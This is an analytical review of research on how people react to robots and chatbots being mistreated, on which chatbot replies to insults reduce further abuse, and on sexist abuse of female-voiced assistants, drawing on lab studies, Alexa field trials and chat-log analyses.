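An onlooker may also copy the abuser. During a trial run of the Yale experiment, a Cozmo knocked down a structure that the participant and the accomplice had built. After watching the accomplice abuse the robot, the participant mildly mistreated it too. The researchers then made the robot's mistakes less serious. Vázquez concluded that people are unlikely to help a robot whose mistakes set them back too much, and may even turn against it.

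Taeshik Gong, a marketing professor at Hanyang University in South Korea, and his team studied how customers react when they see a service robot mistreated. Their paper, *Witnessing robot mistreatment*, appeared online in August 2025. The experiments used videos of a customer mistreating a robot, according to *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment* (2026), a Times Higher Education article that the university sponsored. The team found two ways that watching affects behaviour. In contagion, the observer takes the rudeness as a sign of what is normal there. In empathy, the observer feels for the robot and becomes more considerate.

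The popular account *How do people react when seeing a robot being mistreated?* reports that human-like robots produced more empathy and weaker intentions to be rude. The intention to be rude also spread less among people who considered being moral important to their identity. Participants reported these intentions after watching a clip, whereas the Japanese children in the escalation study actually hit the robot, so that study is better evidence that onlookers copy what they see.

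Gong also warns that disrespect towards robots "risks lowering the threshold for mistreatment of employees" (Willing, 2025, *Customer Reactions to Robot Mistreatment Could Redefine Service Culture*). This is a sensible reason for a hotel to put up a sign, which costs very little. But the accounts of his study report no measure of how customers treated staff, and experiments on whether rudeness to robots carries over to people give only modest support for the worry.

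### From two people in a room to a crowd

These studies measured different things, and only two of them counted what onlookers did.

| Study | Feelings | Judgement of the act | Stepping in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Distress, concern | Degree of mistreatment | Filmed, and reported by participants |
| Connolly and colleagues | Empathy | Degree of mistreatment | Observed |
| Carlson and colleagues | Sympathy | Degree of mistreatment | Not measured |
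| Bartneck and Keijsers | Not measured | Moral acceptability | Not measured |
| Sanoubari and colleagues | Not reported | Wrongness, in viewers' words | Stated willingness |
| Garcia Goo and colleagues | Distress, sympathy, amusement | Not measured | Not measured |
| Yang and colleagues | Anger, guilt | Written opinions | Not measured |
| Gong's team | Empathy | Not reported | Stated intention to be rude |

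In both experiments that counted interventions, the participant was the only person who could help. The victim was a toy within arm's reach that could be set upright in a second, and the man abusing it was no threat to anyone else. By contrast, a shopper who sees three teenagers shoving a patrol robot has to approach strangers, may not be able to lift the machine, and can reasonably assume that a guard will deal with it. Even in the laboratory, one of Tan's participants held back because they thought someone else would be watching.

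Having more people around could make it more or less likely that someone defends the robot. In Tan's experiment, 27 of 48 people (56%) spoke up. If five such people stood around a robot and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would speak up would be 1 − 0.44⁵, or about 98%. But people in groups don't decide independently. Each may wait for someone else or take the others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, which is conformity by omission with people in place of robots. If each person's chance of speaking up fell below about 15%, a group of five would be less likely to include someone who speaks up than one person alone would be to do so.

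There is little evidence about how onlookers respond when a robot is mistreated. Carlson's participants watched in groups, but the researchers only surveyed them. *Too good to be true* gives some reason for pessimism, since 388 passers-by ignored a robot offering free cookies and only 17 ignored a human doing the same. People who ignore a robot offering food seem unlikely to stop and help one that is being mistreated, although a scuffle attracts more attention than an offer of food.

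*Playing the robot's advocate* (2025), a study of how bystanders talk about a robot in public, is a little more hopeful. In one exchange, a man tries to get a robot to stop dancing while two companions watch. One says it hasn't finished its dance, and the other tells him, "you are disturbing him/it". All three laugh. Their defence of the robot resembles the indirect comments that Tan's participants made to the accomplice, although nobody was abusing this robot and the defence was at least half a joke. Joking lets someone object to a stranger's behaviour without starting a quarrel.

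A better test would stage the same mild abuse in a public place, with an actor and a robot that either ignores it or briefly shuts down. Observers could record how many people were nearby, how many spoke up, how many joined in and who acted first. They would need a few hundred scenes rather than a few dozen, because passers-by in one scene influence each other and so count as one case. In half of the scenes, a second actor in the crowd could say "leave it alone" early on. If people hold back because no one else has objected, several more should speak up in those scenes.

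## Chatbot replies to insults, tested in the laboratory and on real users

Someone who insults a chatbot is usually alone with it, so no onlooker can step in and only the chatbot's reply might change what the person does next. Researchers have tested replies by asking people who didn't write the abuse how appropriate a reply is, asking people who did write it how they feel afterwards, and counting how often real users are abusive again. The results disagree, partly because a reply can seem dignified without reducing further abuse.

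Almost all of this research used chatbots and voice assistants from before 2025. Many picked their replies from a script, and even the language models were far weaker than current ones. Their scores are therefore out of date, but the people who insulted them have probably changed less.

### Replies that onlookers find appropriate

*A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019) examines how onlookers judge chatbots' replies to abuse. Cercas Curry and Rieser started from 600,000 conversations with American customers. About 5% contained abuse, most of it sexually explicit. They condensed the abuse into 109 typical remarks and tried these on 12 chatbots and voice assistants, including Alexa and Siri, and on five adult chatbots that served as bad examples. Then 472 crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) rated the 2,441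 replies for appropriateness, defined as acceptable behaviour in a workplace.

Polite refusal, such as "That is not something I feel compelled to answer", did best, averaging 0.480 on a scale from 0 to 1. Saying nothing came second (0.445). Flirting (0.344) and insulting the user back (0.341) did worst, and the other eight kinds of reply fell between 0.39 and 0.43.

Ratings varied widely within each kind of reply, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, more than the gap between the highest and lowest averages. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen polite refusal would have outscored a randomly chosen insult only about 69% of the time. Telling the user off got a middling 0.423, but this category included sarcastic replies, such as one system's answer to a question about porn, "It's about time you showed some interest in my feelings." The score is a poor guide to how people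 would rate a calm statement that the remark was out of line.

Among the 190 raters in the demographic analysis, those aged 45 and over rated jokes at 0.308, while the younger groups rated them between 0.427 and 0.445. Raters under 25 rated evasive replies such as "I don't know" lower than older raters did. Men's and women's ratings didn't differ significantly. Cercas Curry and Rieser compared many replies across several groups without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller age differences may be due to chance.

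The reply raters preferred also depended on the kind of abuse. They rated a telling-off higher after a sexualised insult (0.453) than after a question about the machine's gender or sexuality (0.404). Dodging ranked tenth after such questions but first after sexual demands. Cercas Curry and Rieser conclude that systems should adapt to the severity of the abuse, although they sorted it by kind and didn't measure how severe people found it. On their figures, polite refusal is the safest choice, since it ranked first or second for every kind of abuse. The commercial assistants of 2018 seldom used it. Microsoft's Cortana refused politely 17% of the time and Alexa 2%.

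The raters saw a remark and a reply, but not what the user said next. Cercas Curry and Rieser accept that the ultimate measure has to come from the people talking to the system.

### What people feel after insulting a machine

In *Empathy Is All You Need*, Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020) assigned 98 participants to insult, threaten or swear at three voice-based agents in turn. One agent avoided the abuse, one responded with empathy and one counterattacked. After each conversation, participants reported how guilty, ashamed and angry they felt. They felt guiltier and less angry after talking to the empathetic agent than after talking to either of the others.

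The researchers chose these emotions because earlier work had linked them to aggression. Psychologists usually describe guilt as feeling bad about something you did, and shame as feeling bad about yourself. Guilt tends to make people want to put things right, while shame can turn into anger, so an increase in guilt is the more encouraging result.

Every participant met all three agents, which makes the comparison between replies fairly sensitive. The main weakness is that the researchers told participants to be abusive. People who swear at a pleasant voice on instruction may feel guilty because they have no grievance against it, whereas someone whose voice assistant keeps mishearing them may find sympathy irritating. Participants could probably also guess that a kind reply was expected to make them feel guilty. Cercas Curry and Rieser made the same objection to an earlier study by Chin and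 Yi, and they mention another group whose pilot with a similar setup produced unnatural conversations. Because the abuse was part of the task, the experiment also couldn't show whether any reply would have stopped it.

*Voices that Care Differently* (Chin and Yi, 2022) compared empathy directed at the user with empathy about the agent itself, roughly the difference between "You sound upset" and "I'm upset". The study again had 98 participants, and some of the agents had a face, which was either fixed or changed its expression. Empathy directed at the user did more to produce the moral emotions linked to less abuse, and it made the agent seem more capable. The face had no significant effect, but with only about 33 people for each version, the study could have missed a moderate one.

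This is weak evidence against having chatbots talk about their own hurt feelings. It fits what happened with physical robots, whose sadness sometimes encouraged the people bothering them. But Chin and Yi compared two kinds of empathy, so their result doesn't show how either compares with a plain statement that the abuse should stop.

A newer experiment, described by UCLA Anderson Review, used people who were really angry. Participants wrote at least 80 words about an incident at work that had annoyed them, then discussed it with an AI chatbot, which some believed was a human expert. Reported anger fell in every version of the experiment, and it fell most when the conversation opened by validating the person's feelings. However, the chatbot had no part in the incident. If it had lost a user's file, the user might have reacted badly to being told that it could see why this was so troubling.

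### What Alexa users did next

Li and colleagues avoided the problem of instructed abuse by testing replies on Alexa users who chose to be offensive. Between May and August 2020, anyone who said "let's chat" to an Alexa device might reach their bot, one of several in Amazon's competition. For each conversation, the bot picked one kind of reply, apparently at random, and used it throughout. Users had 13,276 offensive conversations with it.

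The main measure was the re-offence ratio, the share of conversations in which the user was offensive again after the bot's reply. When the bot used plain avoidance ("I'd rather not talk about that"), users were offensive again in about 1,583 of 1,724 conversations, or 92%.

The ratio depends on how well software recognises offensive remarks, a difficult task at the time. In *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) collected real abuse of three conversational systems and found that existing detectors scored below 90% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Li and colleagues used a strict detector to trigger the experiment and a looser one to count re-offences. About 92% of the remarks flagged by the strict detector were offensive. The looser one missed nothing in a test sample, but about 17% of its flags were false alarms, so all the ratios are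 probably somewhat too high. This matters less when comparing replies with each other.

### Where the fall from 92% to 43% comes from

The most effective reply expressed regret that the bot couldn't discuss the topic, then asked about something else, such as the user's favourite musician. It cut re-offending to 43%, from 92% with plain avoidance.

Changing the subject accounted for nearly all of the drop in the ratio. Adding a question about musicians to the bot's avoidance line lowered the ratio from 91.8% to 46.6%, or about 45 of the total 49 percentage points. Replacing the avoidance line with the empathetic one lowered it another 3.4 points, to 43.2%.

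Even the empathetic reply's advantage of three or four points is uncertain. The margins that the paper labels as confidence intervals match one standard error, so a conventional 95% interval would be about twice as wide, running from roughly zero to seven points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made.

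The baseline also makes redirection look better than it might in other comparisons. In the baseline, the bot said "I'd rather not talk about that" and waited. Users who offended again did so about one turn later on average, and the others left almost at once. When the bot offered a new topic, users who offended again took about seven turns to do so, and the others stayed for about 13 more turns. Part of the 92% may therefore reflect how hard it is to continue a conversation when the bot offers nothing to talk about. This baseline doesn't represent a chatbot that declines an insult and then answers the user's question.

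Using the person's name lowered the ratio to 40.6% when the bot also changed the subject. This was the lowest figure in the experiment, though the paper highlights 43%. But the bot could only use a name that the user had volunteered, and people who introduce themselves to a chatbot may already be more cooperative. The name didn't help when the bot stayed on the same subject (93.8% with the name, 91.8% without), which is some evidence against this explanation, although a difference in cooperativeness would be hard to see when almost everyone re-offends. A better test would include only users who had given their names, and use the name with half of them.

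The mild rebuke, in which the bot said a remark was inappropriate and then changed the subject, had a ratio of 47.1%. That is almost the same as avoidance with a new topic, with a 95% interval for the difference from about three points better to four points worse. A designer who doesn't want the bot to ignore abuse can therefore have it object before changing the subject, with little or no increase in further abuse.

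Asking "Why did you say that?" did worst, at 95.2%. Li and colleagues had hoped the question would make people reflect, but it mostly led them to repeat themselves. It may have failed partly because the bot did nothing with the answer. In a sample dialogue from *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, an earlier paper on the same bot, the user explains that the bot wasn't understanding them, and the bot replies "OK" and asks about musicians. A current language model could at least try to work out what it had misunderstood.

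### An earlier run with different results

The earlier paper also reports re-offence ratios for the same eight replies, and some of them are very different.

| Reply | Earlier run | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 55.4% | 91.8% |
| Avoidance + name | 39.1% | 93.8% |
| Avoidance + new topic | 58.3% | 46.6% |
| Avoidance + name + new topic | 34.6% | 40.6% |
| Mild rebuke + new topic | 56.7% | 47.1% |
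| Empathy + new topic | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Asking why | 52.0% | 95.2% |
| Asking why + name | 63.8% | 94.7% |

In the earlier run, adding redirection to plain avoidance made no clear difference, and most of the improvement came from using the person's name. In the later run, most of the improvement came from redirection, and using the name made no clear difference.

A change in how the bot detected abuse might explain some of this, but it can't explain all of it. At first the bot reacted to any phrase on a list of offensive phrases. In the later experiment it reacted only to 500 overtly offensive remarks, or to messages ending in one. That would have left a more determined group of offenders, who would be more likely to re-offend after plain avoidance. But they should also have been harder to distract, yet the ratio for avoidance with a new topic went down.

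The very large effect of redirection therefore appeared in only one of the two runs. Other findings were more consistent. Using the name and changing the subject together gave the lowest ratio both times, empathy worked better than avoidance when both came with a new topic, and the mild rebuke worked about as well as avoidance with a new topic.

Neither run tested a firm boundary, a counterattack or leaving the conversation. Li and colleagues say the competition's rules required them to consider customer satisfaction, which ruled out some strategies. They also measured one conversation at a time, so they couldn't tell whether a user who had been distracted was abusive again in a later conversation.

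### How the three tests disagree

| Reply | Onlookers' rating | Feelings of instructed abusers | Re-offence ratio, later Alexa run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or avoiding politely | 0.480 (best) | More anger and less guilt than with empathy | 91.8% alone, 46.6% with a new topic |
| Empathy | Not rated | Least anger, most guilt | 43.2% with a new topic |
| Telling the user off | 0.423 | Not tested | 47.1% with a new topic |
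| Insulting the user back | 0.341 (worst) | More anger and less guilt than with empathy | Not tested |

"That is not something I feel compelled to answer", which counted as a polite refusal in the onlooker study, is nearly the same reply as "I'd rather not talk about that", which counted as plain avoidance on Alexa. Onlookers preferred this reply to all others, but on its own it was one of the least effective in the later Alexa run. Both results can be right, because a person can think a refusal is the proper response to a lewd remark without expecting it to change anyone's behaviour. For a designer who wants less abuse, the onlookers' ratings are close to useless by themselves. They are more relevant to how a company's chatbot looks to people who see its replies in a screenshot.

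The results for feelings and behaviour seem to agree better, since empathy did best on both. Li and colleagues say they validated the laboratory result on real users, but the agreement is fairly weak because the benefit was small and their bot sympathised only with the user's wish to discuss the topic. Nobody has yet measured how much, if at all, guilt restrains people who abuse chatbots.

### Apologies in 777,453 conversations

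With chat logs, researchers can study how people treat many different chatbots, but they can't control what the chatbots say. Zeng and colleagues used conversations from April to August 2023, when the models included early versions of Claude and GPT-4. They estimated that 0.90% of user messages mistreated the assistant. They started with a much larger count of messages flagged by their word patterns and by a content filter's harassment labels, then checked samples from each group and scaled its count down accordingly.

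| Flagged by | Messages | Share that held up | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,300 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,100 |
| Content filter only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,100 |

That gives about 13,500 real cases in roughly 1.5 million messages, or 0.90%. About half of the real cases that the word patterns caught were pressure or requests for explicit content rather than insults or threats, so outright hostility was even rarer. But both methods missed some mistreatment: one of the researchers read 29 messages that neither had flagged and found it in four, all involving solicitation, role-play pressure or coercion.

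The share of conversations with a harassing message ranged from 0.54% for claude-1 to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. Most of the difference was already present in users' first messages, before the model had replied. The rate for first messages ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models, while the rate for messages after a reply ranged only from 0.34% to 2.26%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly reflect which users each model attracts.

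That seems right, but this comparison used only the content filter, and the audited shares above imply that about 13% of the messages the filter flagged as harassment were aimed at the assistant. The comparison therefore mainly shows which models people ask for toxic content, and is weaker evidence of which ones they insult.

The word patterns classed 3.16% of the messages that followed an apology as hostile, compared with 1.66% of those that followed other replies. After adjusting for refusals, the length of the reply and the stage of the conversation, the odds of hostility were 1.56 times as high after an apology. (At rates this low, odds are almost the same as probabilities.) Adjusting for whether the user had already been hostile reduced the ratio to 1.25. Puzzlingly, across 24 models, those that apologised more tended to receive less hostility after their replies, with a correlation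 of −0.47.

An invented example shows how users can be more hostile after apologies, yet less hostile overall to a model that apologises more. Suppose a careful model apologises in 20% of its replies, and users are hostile after 2% of its apologies and 1% of its other replies. A sloppy model apologises in 5% of its replies, and users are hostile after 6% of its apologies and 3% of its other replies. Within each model, hostility is twice as common after an apology. But overall, users are hostile after 1.2% of the careful model's replies and 3.15% of the sloppy model's.

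Neither pattern shows the effect of apologising itself, because chatbots mostly apologise when something has gone wrong. A user who has just received broken code for the third time may swear whether or not the chatbot says sorry, and the adjustments don't account for the quality of the previous answer. When Zeng and colleagues checked a sample of 53 genuine apologies, 30 came with a refusal or no real answer, so users may have been reacting to the missing answer. The odds of hostility also went up after refusals (1.97 times) and down after longer replies, which fits this explanation.

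The comparison between models has a similar problem. Models with more training in being helpful and polite probably apologise more and also make fewer infuriating mistakes. Zeng and colleagues suggest that these models also attract calmer users. If so, their users should be less hostile from the first message, but apology rates had almost no correlation with first-message hostility (0.05). Fewer mistakes therefore seem the better explanation, though 24 models are too few to be confident. Under either explanation, developers would have no reason to expect kinder users if they made an error-prone model apologise more often.

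An experiment could separate the effect of the apology from that of the mistake. When a user points out an error, the chatbot could reply with one of three responses chosen at random: a corrected answer, a corrected answer with an apology, or an apology alone. If the second group were as calm as the first, the apology would be harmless and the missing fix would be the likely cause of the anger. Zeng and colleagues call for such a test. Until then, they advise developers to treat an empty apology as a sign that the answer needs improving, which is good advice even if apologies turn out to have no effect.

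### Evidence from newer chatbots

Nobody seems to have repeated the Alexa experiment with a current language model. Guey and colleagues test current assistants, but with scripted abuse rather than abuse from real users. Two papers from 2026 come closer in some respects, but neither addresses quite the same question.

In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked with people who had posted toxic comments and tried to get them to reflect on their behavior. In 21% of the conversations, participants swore, dismissed the chatbot, tried to jailbreak it or were otherwise hostile. The chatbots typically stayed calm and kept encouraging reflection. This sometimes brought the conversation back on track, but in many other cases the participant gave up and left.

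After the researchers changed their approach, hostility fell from 29% of conversations in the first wave to 11% in the second, while the share in which participants reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. The waves took place one after the other, so the participants may have differed as well as the chatbots. Still, the 18-point drop is large compared with the later Alexa run, in which the replies that changed the subject were at most 7 points apart, although in the earlier run the gap reached 24. People may also have more reason to be hostile to a chatbot that approaches them about their own conduct than to one they started talking to for fun, which would leave more room for a better approach to help.

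Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, ran a randomised trial on Reddit with people who had insulted other users. When their software detected an insult from someone in the treatment group, a bot posted one of 35 prewritten replies. The researchers then counted that person's later insults across the site. Some kinds of reply reduced later insults, appreciation most of all, and others did not.

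The trial's detector used BERT, a language model from 2018, so the trial is older than its publication date suggests. The bot was a bystander rather than the target, and it posted from accounts on which the researchers also wrote ordinary comments, so many people may have taken it for a human. The design is still useful because Hemphill and colleagues assigned real offenders at random and followed them beyond a single conversation. A company could do the same with people who insult its chatbot, to find out whether a reply changes how they behave the following week.

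Redirection would also have to work differently in a current assistant. The Alexa bot existed only to chat, so any new topic would do. Someone whose spreadsheet is still broken would probably take a question about musicians as another failure to listen. For that user, the closest equivalent is to go back to the spreadsheet with a better answer. A companion app is more like the Alexa bot, except that a language model can pick a subject the user has enjoyed talking about before.

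## Replies to sexist abuse of female-presenting machines

Much of the abuse that people direct at voice assistants is sexual, and the best-known assistants all launched with female-sounding voices. Their replies to sexual insults may therefore suggest something about women as well as machines.

### What assistants said to sexual insults

In early 2017 Leah Fessler, a journalist at Quartz, made sexual remarks to Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Home. The assistants mostly evaded the remarks, sometimes replied graciously or flirtatiously, and rarely objected, according to Nextgov's *We Tested Bots Like Siri and Alexa* (2017). Siri's answers to "You're a bitch" included "I'd blush if I could."

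In *#MeToo*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018) ran a larger audit, using 35 prompts condensed from real users' remarks and ranging from "What is your gender?" to sexual demands. They tested these on the four commercial assistants, older chatbots with hand-written rules, chatbots trained on data, and six adult chatbots included as bad examples. About 22% of the 689 replies were flirtatious, most of them from the adult chatbots. The commercial assistants mostly avoided the remark by saying nothing, claiming not to understand or offering search results.

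Siri was an exception because it usually told the user off for a sexual insult. It had several answers to the same insult, including a coy one and, as Quartz recorded, "There's no need for that". Its reputation for coyness may have come from critics quoting the coy answer, even though an audit would also count the scolding ones.

Filtering a chatbot's training data didn't prevent flirting. Cercas Curry and Rieser trained a chatbot on Reddit exchanges without profanity, and when they asked about the size of its breasts, it replied, "How about you ask me?" The reply sounds flirtatious only after that question, so designers need to check replies alongside the remarks that prompted them.

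UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, made Siri's line famous in 2019 by using it as the title of a report, *I'd Blush If I Could*. According to MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study*, the report found that assistants almost never called a user's words inappropriate, however cruel. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* says the report recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default and program them to discourage gender-based insults.

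### What the companies changed

Amazon told Quartz, in *Apple and Amazon are under fire for Siri and Alexa’s responses*, that in spring 2017 it had created a "disengagement mode" in which Alexa answered sexually explicit questions with lines such as "I'm not going to respond to that". The Next Web's *Alexa needs to shut down sexual harassment by shutting down* (2018) credits the change to the outcry that followed the #MeToo movement, but by Amazon's account the change came months earlier. Apple kept Siri's reply "I'd blush if I could" from 2011 until April 2019, according to HuffPost UK's *People Are Asking Alexa Depressingly Sexist Questions*.

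Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias* describes a repeat of the Quartz test in July 2020.

| Assistant | "You're a bitch", 2017 | "You're a bitch", 2020 | "You're pretty", 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | "I'd blush if I could" (one of several) | "I won't respond to that." | "OK. Is there something I can help you with?" |
| Cortana | "Well, that's not going to get us anywhere." | "Moving on." | "Beauty is in the photoreceptors of the beholder." |
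| Alexa | "Well, thanks for the feedback." | A dismissive noise | "Thanks." |
| Google Assistant | "My apologies, I don't understand." | "Please don't talk to me that way." | "Thanks", with an emoji |

Alexa no longer thanked users for the insult, and Siri no longer responded coyly. Only Google's new reply set a boundary, while Alexa, Siri and Cortana evaded the insult. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, criticizes the updated assistants for deflecting and never saying "no". This criticism is mostly right about insults, though by 2020 Siri and Cortana answered "No" and "Nope" when users asked them for sex.

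### Whether grateful replies teach people to tolerate abuse

UNESCO mainly objects that these replies teach people how to treat women. If a machine that sounds like a woman answers an insult coyly or gratefully, the user or a child in the room learns that women put up with insults. Saniye Gülser Corat, UNESCO's director of gender equality, argued that the assistants' subservience affects how people speak to female voices and "models how women respond". On this view, girls learn from it as well as boys.

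The argument assumes that people hear the machine as a woman, and there is decent evidence that they do. Users tend to assign a gender to an assistant's voice even when the assistant says it has none, according to Brookings' *Voice assistants have a gender bias problem*. In *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) had 120 North American listeners choose adjectives for AI voices from the company ElevenLabs. When voices marketed as flirtatious read a neutral passage, 36% of the adjectives chosen for the female voices were sexual, compared with 18% for the male ones. However, there were only three such voices of each gender, and all three female voices were prompted to sound "breathy", so the difference may come from how the voices were designed rather than how people hear women.

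The evidence that users then treat women worse is much weaker. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite the media equation and research on violent video games, but neither is about insulting a female voice. Experiments testing whether people's behavior toward machines carries over to other people have found at most small effects within minutes of the conversation. Gendered Innovations warns that harassing machines may endanger women and notes that one in five American women have been raped. That figure shows how serious the harm would be, but it isn't evidence that voice assistants contribute to it.

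The press accounts of UNESCO's report mention no experiment comparing users of assistants that respond gratefully to abuse with users of assistants that object. The charge is plausible but unproven. Still, a company doesn't need proof to drop a joke that makes a sexual insult sound welcome, since it loses almost nothing.

### Sara and the Swedish schoolchildren

Companies may worry that a firmer machine will put users off. Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, tested this with 311 pupils aged 10 to 15 at a Swedish school. The pupils watched a video of Sara, a talking robot head with a female face and voice, encouraging a boy and a girl to study robotics. Sara says it would especially like to work with girls, because "the future is too important to be left to men", a slogan the university behind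 the study uses. The boy replies, "Shut up you fucking idiot, girls should be in the kitchen."

Each pupil saw one of three endings. In the control version, Sara says "I won't respond to that", a line borrowed from Siri. In the second, it argues, "That's not true, gender balanced teams make better robots." In the third, it counterattacks, calling the boy an idiot and saying it wouldn't want to work with him anyway. Arguing differs from boundary setting because the robot disputes what the boy said about girls and ignores what he called it.

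The pupils rated Sara's credibility (its expertise, trustworthiness and goodwill) after the video. Before and after the video, they also rated their interest in robotics and their views on girls and computing on a scale from 0 to 4. The table shows the statistically significant results.

| Measure | Refusal | Argument | Counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sara's credibility, girls | Lowest | Highest | Middle |
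| Interest in learning about robotics, girls | No clear change | No clear change | Fell from 2.42 to 2.00 |
| Interest in learning about robotics, boys | Fell from 2.68 to 2.35 | Fell from 2.56 to 2.20 | No clear change |
| "Girls find computer science harder", boys | No clear change | Fell from 1.66 to 1.41 | No clear change |
| "It is important to encourage girls", girls | No clear change | No clear change | Rose from 2.57 to 2.89 |

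Boys' ratings of Sara's credibility didn't depend on the reply, so arguing back made her more credible to girls without making her less credible to boys. The counterattack is harder to recommend because it made girls less keen to learn about robots, even though it left them more convinced that other girls should study computing. Winkle and colleagues suggest that girls who doubted their own technical ability may have imagined the robot berating them too.

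The fall in boys' bias is the most striking result, but also one of the least certain. With four statements, three endings and two genders, there were at least 24 before-and-after comparisons, and about one would have a p-value below .05 by chance. This one had a p-value of .023. Winkle and colleagues also don't report a test of whether bias fell more after the argument than after the other endings. Most of the pupils in the analysis (183 of 301) were under 13 and saw a milder video, in which the boy calls the robot stupid but doesn't make the openly sexist remark about kitchens.

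### The same video in three countries

Winkle, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, showed the kitchen version to 225 adults from universities: 82 in Sweden, 77 in Japan and 66 in the United States. Sara again seemed more credible when it argued than when it refused to respond. The data were about eight times as likely if the two replies differed in credibility as if they didn't, which is moderate evidence. This time the advantage held for men as well as women, with no sign that it varied by country. Women found Sara more credible than men did, whichever reply it gave, and Americans found it more credible than Swedes did.

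Winkle and colleagues say in their discussion that the argument also worked better than the counterattack, but their own analysis found the evidence on that comparison inconclusive. Neither reply meaningfully changed participants' gender bias in any of the countries, so the fall in bias among Swedish boys didn't replicate. Adults may be slower to change their minds than children.

The participants also chose how Sara should respond to behaviour like the boy's. This table gives the approximate share choosing each kind of empathy.

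| Country | Empathy without an apology, men | Empathy without an apology, women | Empathy with an apology, men | Empathy with an apology, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 55% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| United States | 63% | 82% | 8% | 0% |
| Japan | 43% | 57% | 29% | 24% |

The other options were avoidance and counterattack. Counterattack came second in Sweden and the United States but last in Japan. Argument wasn't an option, so these figures can't show that people prefer empathy to argument, which had done best on credibility. The sample line for empathy without an apology, "I understand why you might feel that way", comes close to agreeing with the boy if it follows his remark about the kitchen. People may have picked it for its calm tone.

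In Chin's laboratory studies, participants told to abuse an agent felt guiltiest when it replied with empathy. Winkle and colleagues point out that these empathetic agents nearly always apologised as well, saying that they felt terrible or had messed up. When a female-voiced agent apologises like this to someone who has just abused it, it sets the example that UNESCO objected to. A reply that works well on the abuser can therefore still have a bad effect on onlookers. Winkle and colleagues propose testing a reply that shows empathy and gives a reason but leaves out the apology.

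The two studies show that a female-presenting robot can contradict a sexist remark without losing credibility, at least with people watching a video. They can't show that the old replies taught anyone to tolerate abuse, because none of the Saras thanked the boy or flirted with him.

### The robot in the church

*Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* describes three days in a large working cathedral in the United Kingdom, where a robot asked departing visitors about their visit and answered questions about the building's history. A visitor called the robot "a whore" when it ended an off-topic conversation. It used the same kind of robot head as Sara, and it had a feminine voice but a machine-like face. One of the researchers watched from the church floor and took notes, but there was no video.

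This incident shows that leaving a conversation doesn't reliably protect a female-sounding machine from sexist abuse, and that such abuse can happen even where people are usually respectful. It also suggests that a female voice may be enough to make an insult gendered, since the robot's face was not a woman's. But the visitor might have used the same word if the robot had kept talking, and a male-sounding robot might have received a different insult. The paper doesn't report how many other conversations the robot ended without trouble. If there were fifty, this incident would be little reason to worry about withdrawal.

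### Is the robot preaching?

The people who watched Sara argue weren't bothered by preachiness, though many people would find it irritating if a machine corrected their views. Nearly all the viewers' comments were positive, and the few criticisms were that the robot should be firmer. It may have helped that the reply was only nine words long, unlike the angry Robovie's scolding about bullying, which had no clear effect on children. But the viewers were watching the robot correct a boy played by an actor, and nobody asked people whom the robot had corrected, who are the most likely to feel lectured.

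A more serious objection is that a robot that tries to change people's values is manipulating them. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) argues that robots should call out bad behaviour because they can influence people's moral norms. But that influence could equally be a reason for restraint, since a company would be deciding which opinions millions of machines promote. Some of the Americans who saw Sara refuse to respond thought it was trying to stay neutral or avoid "getting political", and they disagreed about whether that was good.

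Sara's argument doesn't seem manipulative in itself, because it gives a reason openly and the listener can reject it. But if a machine's replies barely affect what people think about women, grateful replies do little harm and arguing back does little good. Anyone who justifies arguing back by the harm grateful replies do has to accept that arguing back is an attempt to influence people.

A boundary such as Google's "Please don't talk to me that way" avoids most of this, because it makes no claim about gender or politics. But it leaves the remark about girls unanswered, which matters more in a classroom than when an adult is alone with a phone.

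### Changing the voice instead

Designers could also make the machine sound less like a woman. According to Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'*, a 2023 experiment found that 18% of interactions with a female-embodied agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male one and 2% for a robot with no gender. If those figures are reliable, choosing a different persona could prevent more sexual remarks than any reply to them.

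By 2020 Google was assigning its default voices at random and naming them after colours, while Siri still defaulted to a female voice in most of the languages that offered both. A Danish project built a "genderless" voice called Q, pitched between 145 and 175 hertz, where listeners find it hard to tell whether a man or a woman is speaking. But Blakemore (2024) reports in *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?* that people quickly assign a gender to any voice, and that most of them prefer a female one. Switching to male voices would introduce a different stereotype, because Ross and colleagues' listeners described those as more dominant. A neutral voice also can't show a female character answering back, as Sara did. And a company that sells submissive companions is unlikely to change the persona its customers are buying.

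Most of this research involved scripted machines, and Zeng and colleagues note that studies of gendered abuse generally predate assistants built on large language models. Their own 2023 logs are of text conversations, so there was no voice to suggest a gender. They still estimate that 0.32% of user messages contained sexual coercion, almost as many as tried to override the model's rules (0.35%). Users evidently put sexual pressure on machines even without a female voice, although the website attracted a lot of erotic role-play, in which users may have given the model a female character. The logs provide little evidence about sexist insults, because the word patterns used to detect identity-based hate were almost useless. Only one of the 76 flagged messages that the researchers checked was a genuine case.

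## AI assistants that stop or leave when users are abusive

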